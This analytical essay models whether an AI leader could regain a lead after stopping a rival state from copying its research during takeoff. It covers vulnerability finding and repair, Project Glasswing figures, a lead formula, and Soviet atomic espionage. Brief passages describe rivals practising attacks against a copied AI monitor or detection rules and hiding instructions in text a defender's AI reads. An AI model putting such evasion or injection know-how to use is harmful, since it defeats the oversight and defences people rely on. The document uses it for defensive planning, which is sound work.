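| 0.8 | 0.95 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | about 0.2 |

As AI improves, both sides move down the table. The number of flaws the rival can use first rises from 18 to 50. It then falls, even though the rival finds more flaws than before, because the leader has already fixed most of them. If both sides improved equally, the rival's total would still fall once each side found more than half the flaws, and would be about 10 when each found 95%.

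The leader does better than that in the last two rows because it searches harder. If the rival's search misses 20% of the flaws, a leader that searches twice as hard might miss only 20% of that 20%, or 4%. In the last row, the leader must search about 2.3 times as hard as the rival. A fivefold advantage in compute would be more than enough if all flaws were equally easy to find, but some are harder to find than others, and a thousand copies of a model may all miss a subtle one. *p* also includes only flaws the leader has fixed, and fixing takes longer than finding.

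An average of eight usable flaws is not safe, because the rival will almost certainly have at least one. Even with an average of 0.2, the rival has about a one in six chance of having one. But a single flaw is rarely enough against a well-designed system. If the rival needed a flaw in each of three independent layers, and had a one in six chance at each, it would succeed about once in 200 attempts. Layers that share software are not independent, so the rival's chance of success would be higher in that case.

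Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. A leader in takeoff would constantly write new code. If that code adds 20 flaws a week and each one stays open for two weeks, the leader always has about 40 open flaws, however well it searched the old code. If it fixes each within a day, it has about three. So an analyst should ask how quickly the leader checks new code, as well as how much old code it has cleaned.

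### Two copies of one model find the same flaws

The formula treats the two searches as independent, but copies of one model are likely to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that overlap between the searches helps the defender. Suppose each side finds 100 of the 200 flaws, and the leader fixes all those it finds. If the searches are independent, the rival is left with 50 flaws it can use. If the leader has found 80 of the rival's 100, the rival is left with 20, and if the overlap is complete, it has none.

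A rival that can read the leader's search records can reverse this effect by sending its own copies of the AI to programs the leader's AI has not examined. In the worst case, the leader would have missed all 100 of the rival's flaws, so the same amount of searching could leave the rival with anything from no usable flaws to 100. The rival could also train its copy further on unusual kinds of flaw, so that it no longer searches the way the leader's does.

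There is a little evidence that different parties find the same flaws in practice. Anthropic keeps a public record of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted two duplicates in this record in early September and about 1,670 in early November. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. Some of the duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own findings, so this is weak evidence about whether two opposing states would find the same flaws.

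The leader can estimate how many flaws remain by searching twice and counting how many flaws both searches find. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. If one search finds 120 flaws, a second finds 100, and 80 are on both lists, the estimated total is 120 × 100 ÷ 80, or 150. The two searches found 140 between them, so about ten remain. The estimate is too low when both searches tend to miss the same flaws, so the leader should use two different models, or a model and a human team.

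### What the rival gains by reading the defensive work

The most dangerous thing the leader can write down is a list of the flaws it has found but not yet fixed. Suppose its AI finds 190 of 200 flaws and it fixes 80% of those in time, leaving 38 on the list. If the rival finds half of all the flaws on its own, it has 24 usable flaws without the list. With the list, it has 43, which are the 38 listed flaws and half of the 10 that the leader missed. If the leader instead fixes 99% of what it finds, the list only raises the rival's total from about six to about seven.

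A watched leader can therefore harm itself by finding flaws faster than it can fix them. In the same example, if it found 190 flaws and fixed none, the rival would learn about all 190. It would do better to search one system at a time and finish the repairs before starting the next, or to keep the list with its other security plans, out of the rival's reach.

Cryptographers have long designed systems on the assumption that the enemy knows everything about them except the key. An AI leader whose rivals can see its model weights and research results needs to design all its defences on the same assumption.

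| Defence | If the rival can read about it |
|---|---|
| Removing code that outsiders can reach | Works as before, because there is nothing left to attack |
| A proof that a program does what its specification requires | Works as before, though the rival can look for mistakes in the specification |
| Encryption with keys in separate hardware | Works while the keys stay there |
| A finished repair | Protects updated machines and shows the rival how to attack the others |
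| A rule for detecting intruders | The rival can test its attacks until one gets past the rule |
| A list of unfixed flaws | Helps the rival more than the leader |

Cryptographic keys need particular care if the rival can see nearly everything else. The rival can copy any key stored in an ordinary file as soon as it reads the file. Special hardware can generate a key from random physical noise and use it without releasing it, so the rival could read the program that uses the key and still not learn the key. The leader would also have to replace all its old keys, since it could not know which ones the rival had copied.

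A rival can practise against detection rules in private, just as it can against an AI monitor it has copied. The leader can make this practice less useful by having secret hardware choose at random which checks to run each day, so that the rival knows every possible check but not which ones it will face.

### Less exposed code, safer languages and proofs

Removing exposed code is probably the simplest defence that is safe to let a rival watch. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects totalling over five million lines of code. Claude looked for code that outsiders could reach without good reason, and for settings that weakened security when combined. It found nearly 500 problems, one of them 21 years old.

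One of the projects was OpenSSH, a program that many organisations use to control computers remotely. Anyone who connected could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though the feature it served was off by default. After Anthropic reported this, the developers changed the program so that people who haven't logged in can no longer reach about a fifth of the code. Nobody had to find the flaws in that fifth first, and Anthropic points out that this sort of change also protects against flaws attackers are already using in secret.

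A leader could go further and rewrite its software in safer programming languages. Microsoft and Google have each said that about 70% of the serious security flaws in some of their main products came from memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. If a rewrite removed 70% of the 200 flaws in the example and added no new ones, 60 would be left. With *q* and *p* both at 0.5, the rival could then use 15 flaws instead of 50.

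Rewriting a large program used to take years, so few organisations did it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions using AI to rewrite large codebases as a possible way to strengthen defences. AI has already helped with one such rewrite, porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to a safer language in July 2026. But a rewritten program can pass all the old program's tests and still contain new mistakes, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. The leader can catch many of these mistakes by running both versions on the same millions of inputs and investigating every difference, but an attacker may find an input that the leader never tried.

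Formal verification can rule out whole classes of error. A programmer writes down exactly what a program must do, then proves mathematically that it does so for every possible input. This is slow work for people. An Australian team spent about 20 person-years on the proof for the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of a small operating system. At that rate, five million lines would take over 11,000 person-years. AI systems that did the work of 100 of these experts could have finished the seL4 proof in about ten weeks, if they could divide it up, but the leader would still have to be selective. It could verify the few programs that guard the weights and keep all other software away from the weights.

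Proofs also help a leader that does not fully trust its own AI, because a small, simple program can check a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it was loyal. But the specification can still be wrong, so someone has to read it. A proof about software also assumes that the chip works as its makers describe, and it doesn't protect against an employee with a legitimate password.

### What defenders found and fixed in 2026

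The best recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, which began with about 50 organisations. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about a month. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also aims to help defenders by using AI to review code, work out likely attacks and detect intruders.

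The same abilities help attackers. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. This is good evidence that a model can carry out many steps of an attack in sequence, but much weaker evidence of how a real attack would go if the defenders were using the same model. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In the example's terms, *q* is already high for the kinds of flaw in that test.

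Developers have not fixed flaws as fast as AI has found them. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By late May the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' developers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

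Anthropic noted that it was early in the usual 90-day period for repairs and expected many more fixes. The number of fixes in its public record has risen only slowly since. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in the record on 2 November, of which 217 were labelled "fixed". Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

These figures make the repair rate look worse than it is. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, so the developers may not have known about many of the others. The record also misses some fixes, since VulnCheck found 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. Even after a generous correction, far more flaws would have been found than fixed.

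The number of findings that matter is also in dispute. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's new scanning service, and 85 met the company's standard for reporting, 11 were duplicates and one was wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). But VulnCheck reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Some of this gap may arise because, as Anthropic admits, its reports can be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws. That is reassuring about criminals, but a state saving a flaw for a top-priority target would try not to be noticed.

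Defenders have had more encouraging results when repairing their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for companies, its customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says these fixes came faster than open-source ones mainly because companies can change their own software directly, whereas open-source fixes usually go through volunteers. A leading AI developer could also directly fix the software it writes, and could repair its own copies of open-source programs without waiting for anyone else.

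The open-source figures show what happens if a defender uses AI only to find flaws, though they aren't a forecast for the leader. By May, developers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If *p* were also 14% and the rival found half of the 200 flaws, the rival would have 86 it could use. The leader needs AI that can also confirm flaws, write repairs, test them and install them with little human help. Human checking was still holding Anthropic back in October, when it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000.

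### Withers and Schneier on who benefits

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) worried that the advantage would move to attackers. He thought AI had so far helped defenders on balance, because it let them watch large networks and respond quickly, but he gave three reasons this might change. The best AI is becoming expensive to run, so defenders may not be able to afford it across all their systems, while an attacker can use it on one weak point. AI could also carry out whole attacks at machine speed. Finally, AI makes mistakes, which an attacker can tolerate more easily than a defender, whose own systems might stop working as a result.

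For a leader whose rivals can see its weights and research, the most important argument is about how much work each side has to do, because this can outweigh an advantage in compute. Suppose the leader has 100 systems to protect and 50 units of AI work available, while the rival has 10 units. If the leader divides its work evenly, each system gets half a unit. The rival can put all 10 units into attacking one system, where it uses 20 times as much AI work as the leader. If the leader cuts the number of systems that matter to five, it can put 10 units into each and match the rival everywhere. In this example, that reduction helps the leader as much as a twentyfold increase in chips. The leader's work also lasts longer, because a fixed flaw stays fixed, while the rival has to start again with each new target.

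Withers's other two points are less worrying for a single laboratory. Fast attacks mostly hurt defenders who rely on people to respond, but the leader would have AI systems monitoring for attacks at all times. A company racing through takeoff could probably tolerate more false alarms and broken services than a hospital. His report predates Mythos Preview, but the slow repairs since then fit his view that AI may help attackers sooner than defenders.

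The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was more hopeful in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay he calls deliberately optimistic. He imagined AI finding and fixing flaws as a normal part of writing software. New programs would then have few easily found flaws, which would favour the defender. He was less sure about old software, because some of it has no one to repair it and some cannot be updated at all. He also doubted that AI would become as good at repairing flaws as at finding them, since a repair requires more testing and a better understanding of the whole program.

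Schneier listed five unknowns, and two of them have different answers for a leader whose rivals can see its work. One is how well AI can find flaws in commercial software without seeing the source code. The rival can read the leader's source code, so the leader has already lost the protection of keeping it hidden. Another is how quickly customers will install repairs. The leader is its own customer and can order an update the same day. The other three are how good AI will become at writing secure code, how plentiful the remaining flaws will be, and how subtle they will be. Those answers would be the same for a watched leader as for anyone else.

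His last unknown is whether attackers can manipulate the defenders' AI, for example by hiding instructions in text that it reads. He called this "a biggie" and was unsure whether anyone would ever solve it. The watched leader is worse off here than most defenders, because the rival can practise attacks on an exact copy of its AI. Although Schneier and Withers reach different conclusions, both expect the outcome to depend on how fast and reliably defenders can act on what AI finds, and Schneier's optimism is mostly about software not yet written.

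### Securing one laboratory and securing a whole society

The leader can recover if it protects its own laboratory, even while the rest of the country remains easy to attack. One laboratory is much easier to protect, because a single management can order a software rewrite, disconnect a building or replace every computer of a certain type. The laboratory can also concentrate its AI on a small number of systems, and if an update breaks something, a few researchers lose a day's work.

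A society has millions of defenders, and most are short of time and money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organisations that are slow to adopt new technology, which it calls trailing-edge organisations. Attackers used to need scarce experts, and the paper cites a 2017 finding that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. AI removes much of that limit for attackers, while a small hospital may still run the same old software with nobody to update it. If 10,000 organisations each had a 99% chance of keeping a rival out, the rival would get into about 100.

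Early access programmes directly help only the organisations inside them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the original 50 or so. They include makers of widely used software, so the benefit also reaches their users, but only those who install the updates. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July essay, Schneier argues that AI lets people do damage without the years of training that usually teach restraint. He expects a more volatile world and thinks defenders will have to use AI too.

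Some dangers may favour the attacker however much the defender spends. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very good model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Defenders are better placed in computer security, because they can repair a program in ways they cannot repair the human body.

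The two problems overlap. The leader's datacentres depend on outside companies for electricity, cooling and spare parts, and a rival that cannot break into the laboratory may attack its power supplier instead. An analyst should treat any company whose failure could stop the leader's work within a few weeks as part of the laboratory, and ask whether that company is as well protected as the laboratory itself.

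The leader's defensive research can also make everyone else less safe. The leader uses much of the same software as hospitals, banks and power companies. When its AI finds a flaw in a common program, the rival reads about it at once and can use it against those organisations, even if the leader repairs its own machines within the hour. Telling the program's developers immediately would help, but their users may take weeks to install the update. The leader can avoid some of this by writing its own replacements for common programs, because a flaw in software that only the leader uses doesn't expose anyone else.

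## Combine the estimates with the speed of takeoff

A short formula combines the compute ratio, the copying delay and the date when the leader closes the leak into an estimate of the lead. The formula also uses the remaining takeoff time τ (tau), which is how long the leader needs, after closing the leak, to reach the capability level that matters.

### The lead formula

On the day the leak closes, the rival has in working use everything the leader had *d* months earlier, where *d* is the copying delay. It still has to do the work the leader did in those *d* months, and then the work the leader will do in the next τ months. With a compute ratio of *k*, the rival takes *k*^λ times as long as the leader over the same work. It therefore finishes after *k*^λ(τ + *d*) months, while the leader finishes after τ. The difference is the lead:

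lead = (*k*^λ − 1)τ + *k*^λ·*d*

The part with τ is what the leader gains by working faster after the leak closes. The part with *d* is the original copying delay, which grows because the rival must now work out for itself what it would otherwise have copied.

If the leader has five times the rival's compute and copying takes a month, the formula gives these results in months:

| Remaining takeoff time (τ) | λ | Rival finishes after | Lead |
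|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 45 | 37 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

If the leader never closes the leak, the rival stays one month behind to the end, however many chips the leader has.

The formula assumes that neither side's compute changes after the leak closes, that the two sides would progress equally fast with the same knowledge and chips, and that the leader puts all its compute into AI research from that day on. It still holds if research speeds up enormously as the models improve, or slows down as ideas run out, as long as the rival is slower by the same factor at every stage.

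The part with *d* slightly overstates the lead. The rival spends some of the copying delay adapting files it already has, and it can continue adapting them after the leak closes. If adaptation took up the whole month, the longest lead in the table would be 33 months instead of 37.

### A worked example with a fifth of the compute

One participant in an online discussion of model theft worked through a similar case. Country X has an AI that can automate 90% of AI research. It needs four months to train a much better one, and four more to train something close to superintelligence. Country Y has a copy of the first AI but a fifth of X's compute, so each step takes it 20 months. X finishes after eight months and Y after 40, so X leads by 32 months. With τ at 8, *k* at 5, λ at 1 and no copying delay, the formula also gives 32. This match only checks the arithmetic, because both calculations assume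 that research speed is proportional to compute. With λ at 0.5, Y would need about 18 months and X would lead by about ten months.

In the example, Y would have needed about 18 months to build a comparable model without the stolen one, so X would have led by 50 months. The theft therefore shortens X's lead by about 18 months but leaves most of it intact.

The participant still thought the theft was very dangerous, because neither side would know these numbers. X might estimate that each step will take X two to eight months and Y five to 80. Since the ranges overlap, X cannot rule out losing, and may rush through the period when it most needs to be careful. But the overlap probably exaggerates the danger. If a step is hard for one country, it will usually be hard for the other, and Y will still take about five times as long. Y wins only if X has misjudged Y's chips or methods, or if Y has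 discovered something that X has not.

### The rival's hidden research

The rival could well have made such discoveries. It reads the leader's results and also does its own research, which the leader cannot see. It may therefore have better algorithms than the leader when it loses access.

The size of this effect depends on the length of the exposure, *x* months, and the share *u* of the rival's own research that produces useful findings the leader does not have. The rival works at 1/*k*^λ of the leader's speed, so these findings would take the leader *u*·*x*/*k*^λ months. The rival would have needed *k*^λ times as long to make them later, so the two factors cancel and the lead shrinks by *u*·*x* months, whatever the compute ratio.

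If the exposure lasts one year and 25% of the rival's research is original, the leader loses three months. A 12-month lead falls to nine months, and a 4.7-month lead falls to 1.7 months. If half of the rival's research is original, the leader loses six months, and a rival that started 4.7 months behind finishes first.

Nobody knows what *u* would be. A leader with five times the compute would rediscover much of what the rival found. But a rival that can read the leader's plans can choose subjects the leader is neglecting, which raises *u*. Any compute the rival uses to break in lowers *u*, because it can't use that compute for AI research.

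Stolen models also speed up the hidden research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* estimates that China could raise its research speed by nearly 50% by stealing the scenario's first model that is good at AI research. A rival may gain further by combining stolen findings with its own. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), sharing improvements between research organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying, even when no organisation's research would be self-amplifying on its own. A spying rival gets much of the benefit of sharing without giving anything back. It loses that benefit when the leak closes, so its research may slow by more than the formula implies.

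### Changes in compute and research speed

The longest leads are the least reliable because they assume constant compute, which is reasonable over two months but not over four years. In the case with the 37-month lead, the rival works alone for 45 months. If both sides instead doubled their compute every year, the leader would finish after about 6.6 months and the rival after 22, so the lead would be about 16 months. With λ at 0.5, the same growth would cut the 12-month lead to about nine.

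A rival that has lost its source would also have a strong reason to gather more chips. In *AI 2027*, China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute, and a single national project ends up with nearly half of that and over 80% of the country's new chips. A lack of money might hold a real project back. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so the state would probably have to pay.

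Security also slows the leader. If strict isolation makes its research 30% slower after the leak closes, eight months of work takes 11.4 months, and a 12-month lead shrinks to under nine. Defensive work during the exposure period shortens the lead less, because it displaces AI research that the rival would mostly have copied.

Some waiting takes both sides equally long. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, highlights the generation time, which is the time from one improved AI to the next AI it helps build. He shows that growth cannot head towards infinity at a fixed date unless this time rapidly shrinks towards zero. In the example of countries X and Y, suppose half of X's eight months is waiting that extra chips cannot shorten. Y then needs 24 months instead of 40, and X's lead falls from 32 months to 16. An analyst who has already chosen a low λ to allow for such waiting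 should not subtract it again.

One omission favours the leader, because some of its best methods may do little for a rival with less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The paper gives an extreme case in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, its algorithmic efficiency or its training compute. If the leader has 10 units of each, and the rival has copied the algorithms but has only 2 units of compute, the leader's capability is 10 × 10 = 100 and the rival's is 2 × 2 = 4. The rival has a fifth of the leader's compute but only a twenty-fifth of its capability. The real effect is probably much smaller, but stolen methods may still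 be worth less to the rival than to the leader.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

The leader cannot choose τ directly. If takeoff lasts *T* months and the leader takes *x* months from the start to close the leak, then τ = *T* − *x*. The next table shows the lead in months, assuming five times the compute, a copying delay of one month and λ = 0.5.

| Length of takeoff | Leak closed after 6 months | Leak closed after 18 months |
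|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 1 |
| 2 years | 24 | 10 |
| 5 years | 69 | 54 |

In a one-year takeoff, a leader that needs 18 months gets nothing from its extra chips. The five-year figures are far too high to take literally, because compute would change greatly over that time.

A faster takeoff shortens *T*, but it shortens only part of *x*, because AI does little to speed up construction and vetting. Suppose these take nine months however good the AI is. In a two-year takeoff, the leader has 15 months left after closing the leak, which give it a lead of about 21 months. In a one-year takeoff, it has three months left and a lead of about six months, less than a third as long.

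A six-month lead may still be worth having in a fast takeoff, because more progress happens each month. If AIs also did safety research, the leader could do more of it in six months than it could today. Negotiations would go no faster, so faster progress would not make up for the lost lead time if the leader wanted that time for diplomacy.

A slow takeoff gives the leader more time to build, vet and recover, but it also gives the rival more time to break in again. One successful break-in would cut the lead to about a month. To keep its whole lead, the leader has to keep the rival out until the rival would have finished on its own. That is *k*^λ(τ + *d*) months after the leak closes, or 20 months for the 12-month lead. If the rival has a 5% chance of getting back in each month, the leader has about a 36% chance of keeping it out that long. If takeoff lasts five years and the leader closes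 the leak after 18 months, it has to keep the rival out for another eight years. Its chance of doing so is under 1%, and would be only 38% even if the monthly risk were 1%.

An analyst should therefore be suspicious of a very long calculated lead. A moderately slow takeoff suits the leader best, because the leader can finish its security work with time to spare and does not have to defend the result for a decade.

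### How fast AI research is speeding up

The best recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and published their report on 5 November 2026. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

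Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed the most important evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, from the published report. A co-founder said the material could have helped competitors speed up their own research. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

Even with everything else fixed, whether the leader recovers can depend on where the true value falls in METR's range. Suppose the leader has 24 months of work left at the old pace and needs nine months to stop its research results leaking. Suppose also that the compute ratio is 5, λ is 0.5 and copying takes a month.

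| Pace of research | Length of takeoff | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old pace | 18 months | 14 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 1 month |

At three times the old pace, the leader reaches its goal before it closes the leak. The pace in this example is constant, but a real takeoff would keep getting faster and leave even less time.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would be less willing to lose than all its human researchers, is likely to arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

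Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in research judgement and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does both gave a date by the end of 2027. Extending engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement supports the forecast less than agreement between independent methods would.

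If the level that matters is AI that can do all white-collar work, and it arrives at the end of 2027, takeoff will last about 13 months from November 2026. A leader starting at SL3 might need 15 to 18 months to secure its research results, which would be too late to keep the rival from seeing them during takeoff. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, of a superhuman AI researcher built soon.

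The forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now think it was. They published the new forecast quickly and warned that it might contain errors. An analyst should expect the estimates to change again, in either direction.

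### The dispute over these forecasts

Several other people have shortened their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees a risk of AI taking over within six to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *AI #193*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic has told investors it may soon meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. This disclosure is unusually specific, although companies tend to list every risk they can think of in documents for investors. Mother Jones notes that even most people who fear such outcomes still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

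In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He cites OpenAI's figures on the length of real research tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October, this length grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's benchmark trend would predict. Real work is messier than a test that a computer can mark, so Naam's measure is closer to what takeoff requires. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR's report is about Anthropic alone. AI could be helping one company more than the other, or it could be improving quickly on clear tasks and slowly on messy ones.

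Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while without starting a takeoff.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

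The length of takeoff depends on whether progress would keep speeding up without more chips or people, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Better AI helps find better algorithms, which produce better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if each round of this loop brings a larger proportional gain than the last.

They express the condition as a product of three numbers, which must be greater than 1:

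- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms.
- The effect of capability on research is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point. This is the number nobody has measured well.

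Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. To see how close developers were to that threshold, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure was probably too high, so the true gain would be lower still.

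However, the gain per point has probably been rising. A step from one early language model to the next did nothing for AI research, while recent steps have helped a great deal. The gain from the latest points could therefore be much higher than the average over all 16. Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's report that the gain per point must have risen recently. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), who co-wrote the paper, describe the calculation as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

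Earlier work at the research organisation Forethought asked whether automated AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite its 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson among studies which estimate that past algorithmic progress would not have sustained itself. The case for an explosion depends on the extra feedback loop created when AI does the research. A simple model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used, gives superintelligence in about a year if such an explosion happens, but does not show that one will happen.

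The loop could stop if experiments need more chips than developers have, good training data runs short, or AI uses up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of the work than at others, which could produce a growth spurt that ends when the parts AI does less well limit progress. Progress might also speed up mainly in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. That could help a watched leader, because AI would speed up the software part of its security work while the rest of takeoff took longer, but it would also help the rival find flaws.

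An explosion that soon runs out of ideas would produce a short lead. In an illustration from *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic research 100 times as fast. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI would run out after 18 to 37 days. A rival with a fifth of the compute, starting from the same point and with λ at 1, would run out about two and a half to five months after the leader. From then on, the leader could stay ahead only by having more chips to run its models on.

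If the loop sustains itself, a modest gap in time can produce an enormous gap in capability. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between companies or states could turn into large differences in power.

### The inputs that decide the answer

The final table starts from a compute ratio of 5, a λ of 0.5, eight months of remaining takeoff and a copying delay of one month, which give a lead of 12 months. Each row changes one input. Security matters most, since without it the other inputs are irrelevant. λ and the remaining takeoff time matter next most. Nobody can measure λ before takeoff, but the leader can lengthen the remaining takeoff time by preparing early. Copying delay matters much less, except when little of the takeoff is left.

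The inputs also multiply one another's effects. If the leader has twice the rival's compute, λ is 0.3 and two months are left, the lead is under two months. If the leader has ten times the compute, λ is 1 and 18 months are left, the lead is over 14 years. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding which estimate to improve next than for predicting the lead.

| Input | Change | Lead in months |
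|---|---|---|
| Security | Rival gets back in before the leader finishes | 1 |
| Returns to compute (λ) | 0.3 to 1 | 7 to 37 |
| Remaining takeoff time (τ) | 2 to 18 months | 5 to 24 |
| Compute ratio (*k*) | 2 to 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Rival's hidden research | Half original, over a year of exposure | 6 |
| Copying delay (*d*) | One week to three months | 10 to 17 |
| Leader's research speed | 30% slower because of security | 9 |
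| Growth in compute | Both sides double every year | 9 |

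## Compare the result with past thefts of technology

No AI leader has yet lost its secrets, shut its rival out and pulled ahead, so nobody can test the lead formula directly. But researchers can test parts of it against older thefts. The Soviet Union used spies to copy the American atomic bomb, East Germany used them to copy West German industrial technology for two decades, and several communist states copied IBM's computers. Each still needed factories and materials to use the stolen information, so historians and economists can partly separate the value of the secrets from the value of those resources.

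### Soviet atomic espionage

In 1941, Soviet spies in London obtained a secret British report that a uranium bomb was feasible. The most valuable material came later, from the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where American and British scientists designed the first bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived there in August 1944 and passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Ted Hall, who began spying at 19, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also supplied information about the plutonium bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Why spy?* (2015) that the spies together gave the Soviet Union a reasonably complete understanding of implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates.

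Army security officers listened to phone calls and read letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos, so an American official who judged the leak by that count in 1948 would have concluded that there was none. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946, continued to spy until 1949 and confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had deciphered old Soviet messages. Prosecutors never charged Hall. Other names came out decades later, including George Koval, an American engineer whom Fortune (2023) describes as a recently revealed agent. The exposure period lasted about eight years, though the richest part was between 1944 and 1946, and it ended mostly because the spies changed jobs.

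The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a replica of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union had the design by mid-1945, so copying it took about four years. Some of that delay came from Soviet secrecy and distrust. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell his colleagues about the spies. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on work by the historian David Holloway, describes how he proposed promising lines of research and dropped ideas into seminars, leaving the other physicists to do the research themselves. Soviet leaders also felt no urgency until after Hiroshima, partly because the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, doubted what his spies sent him.

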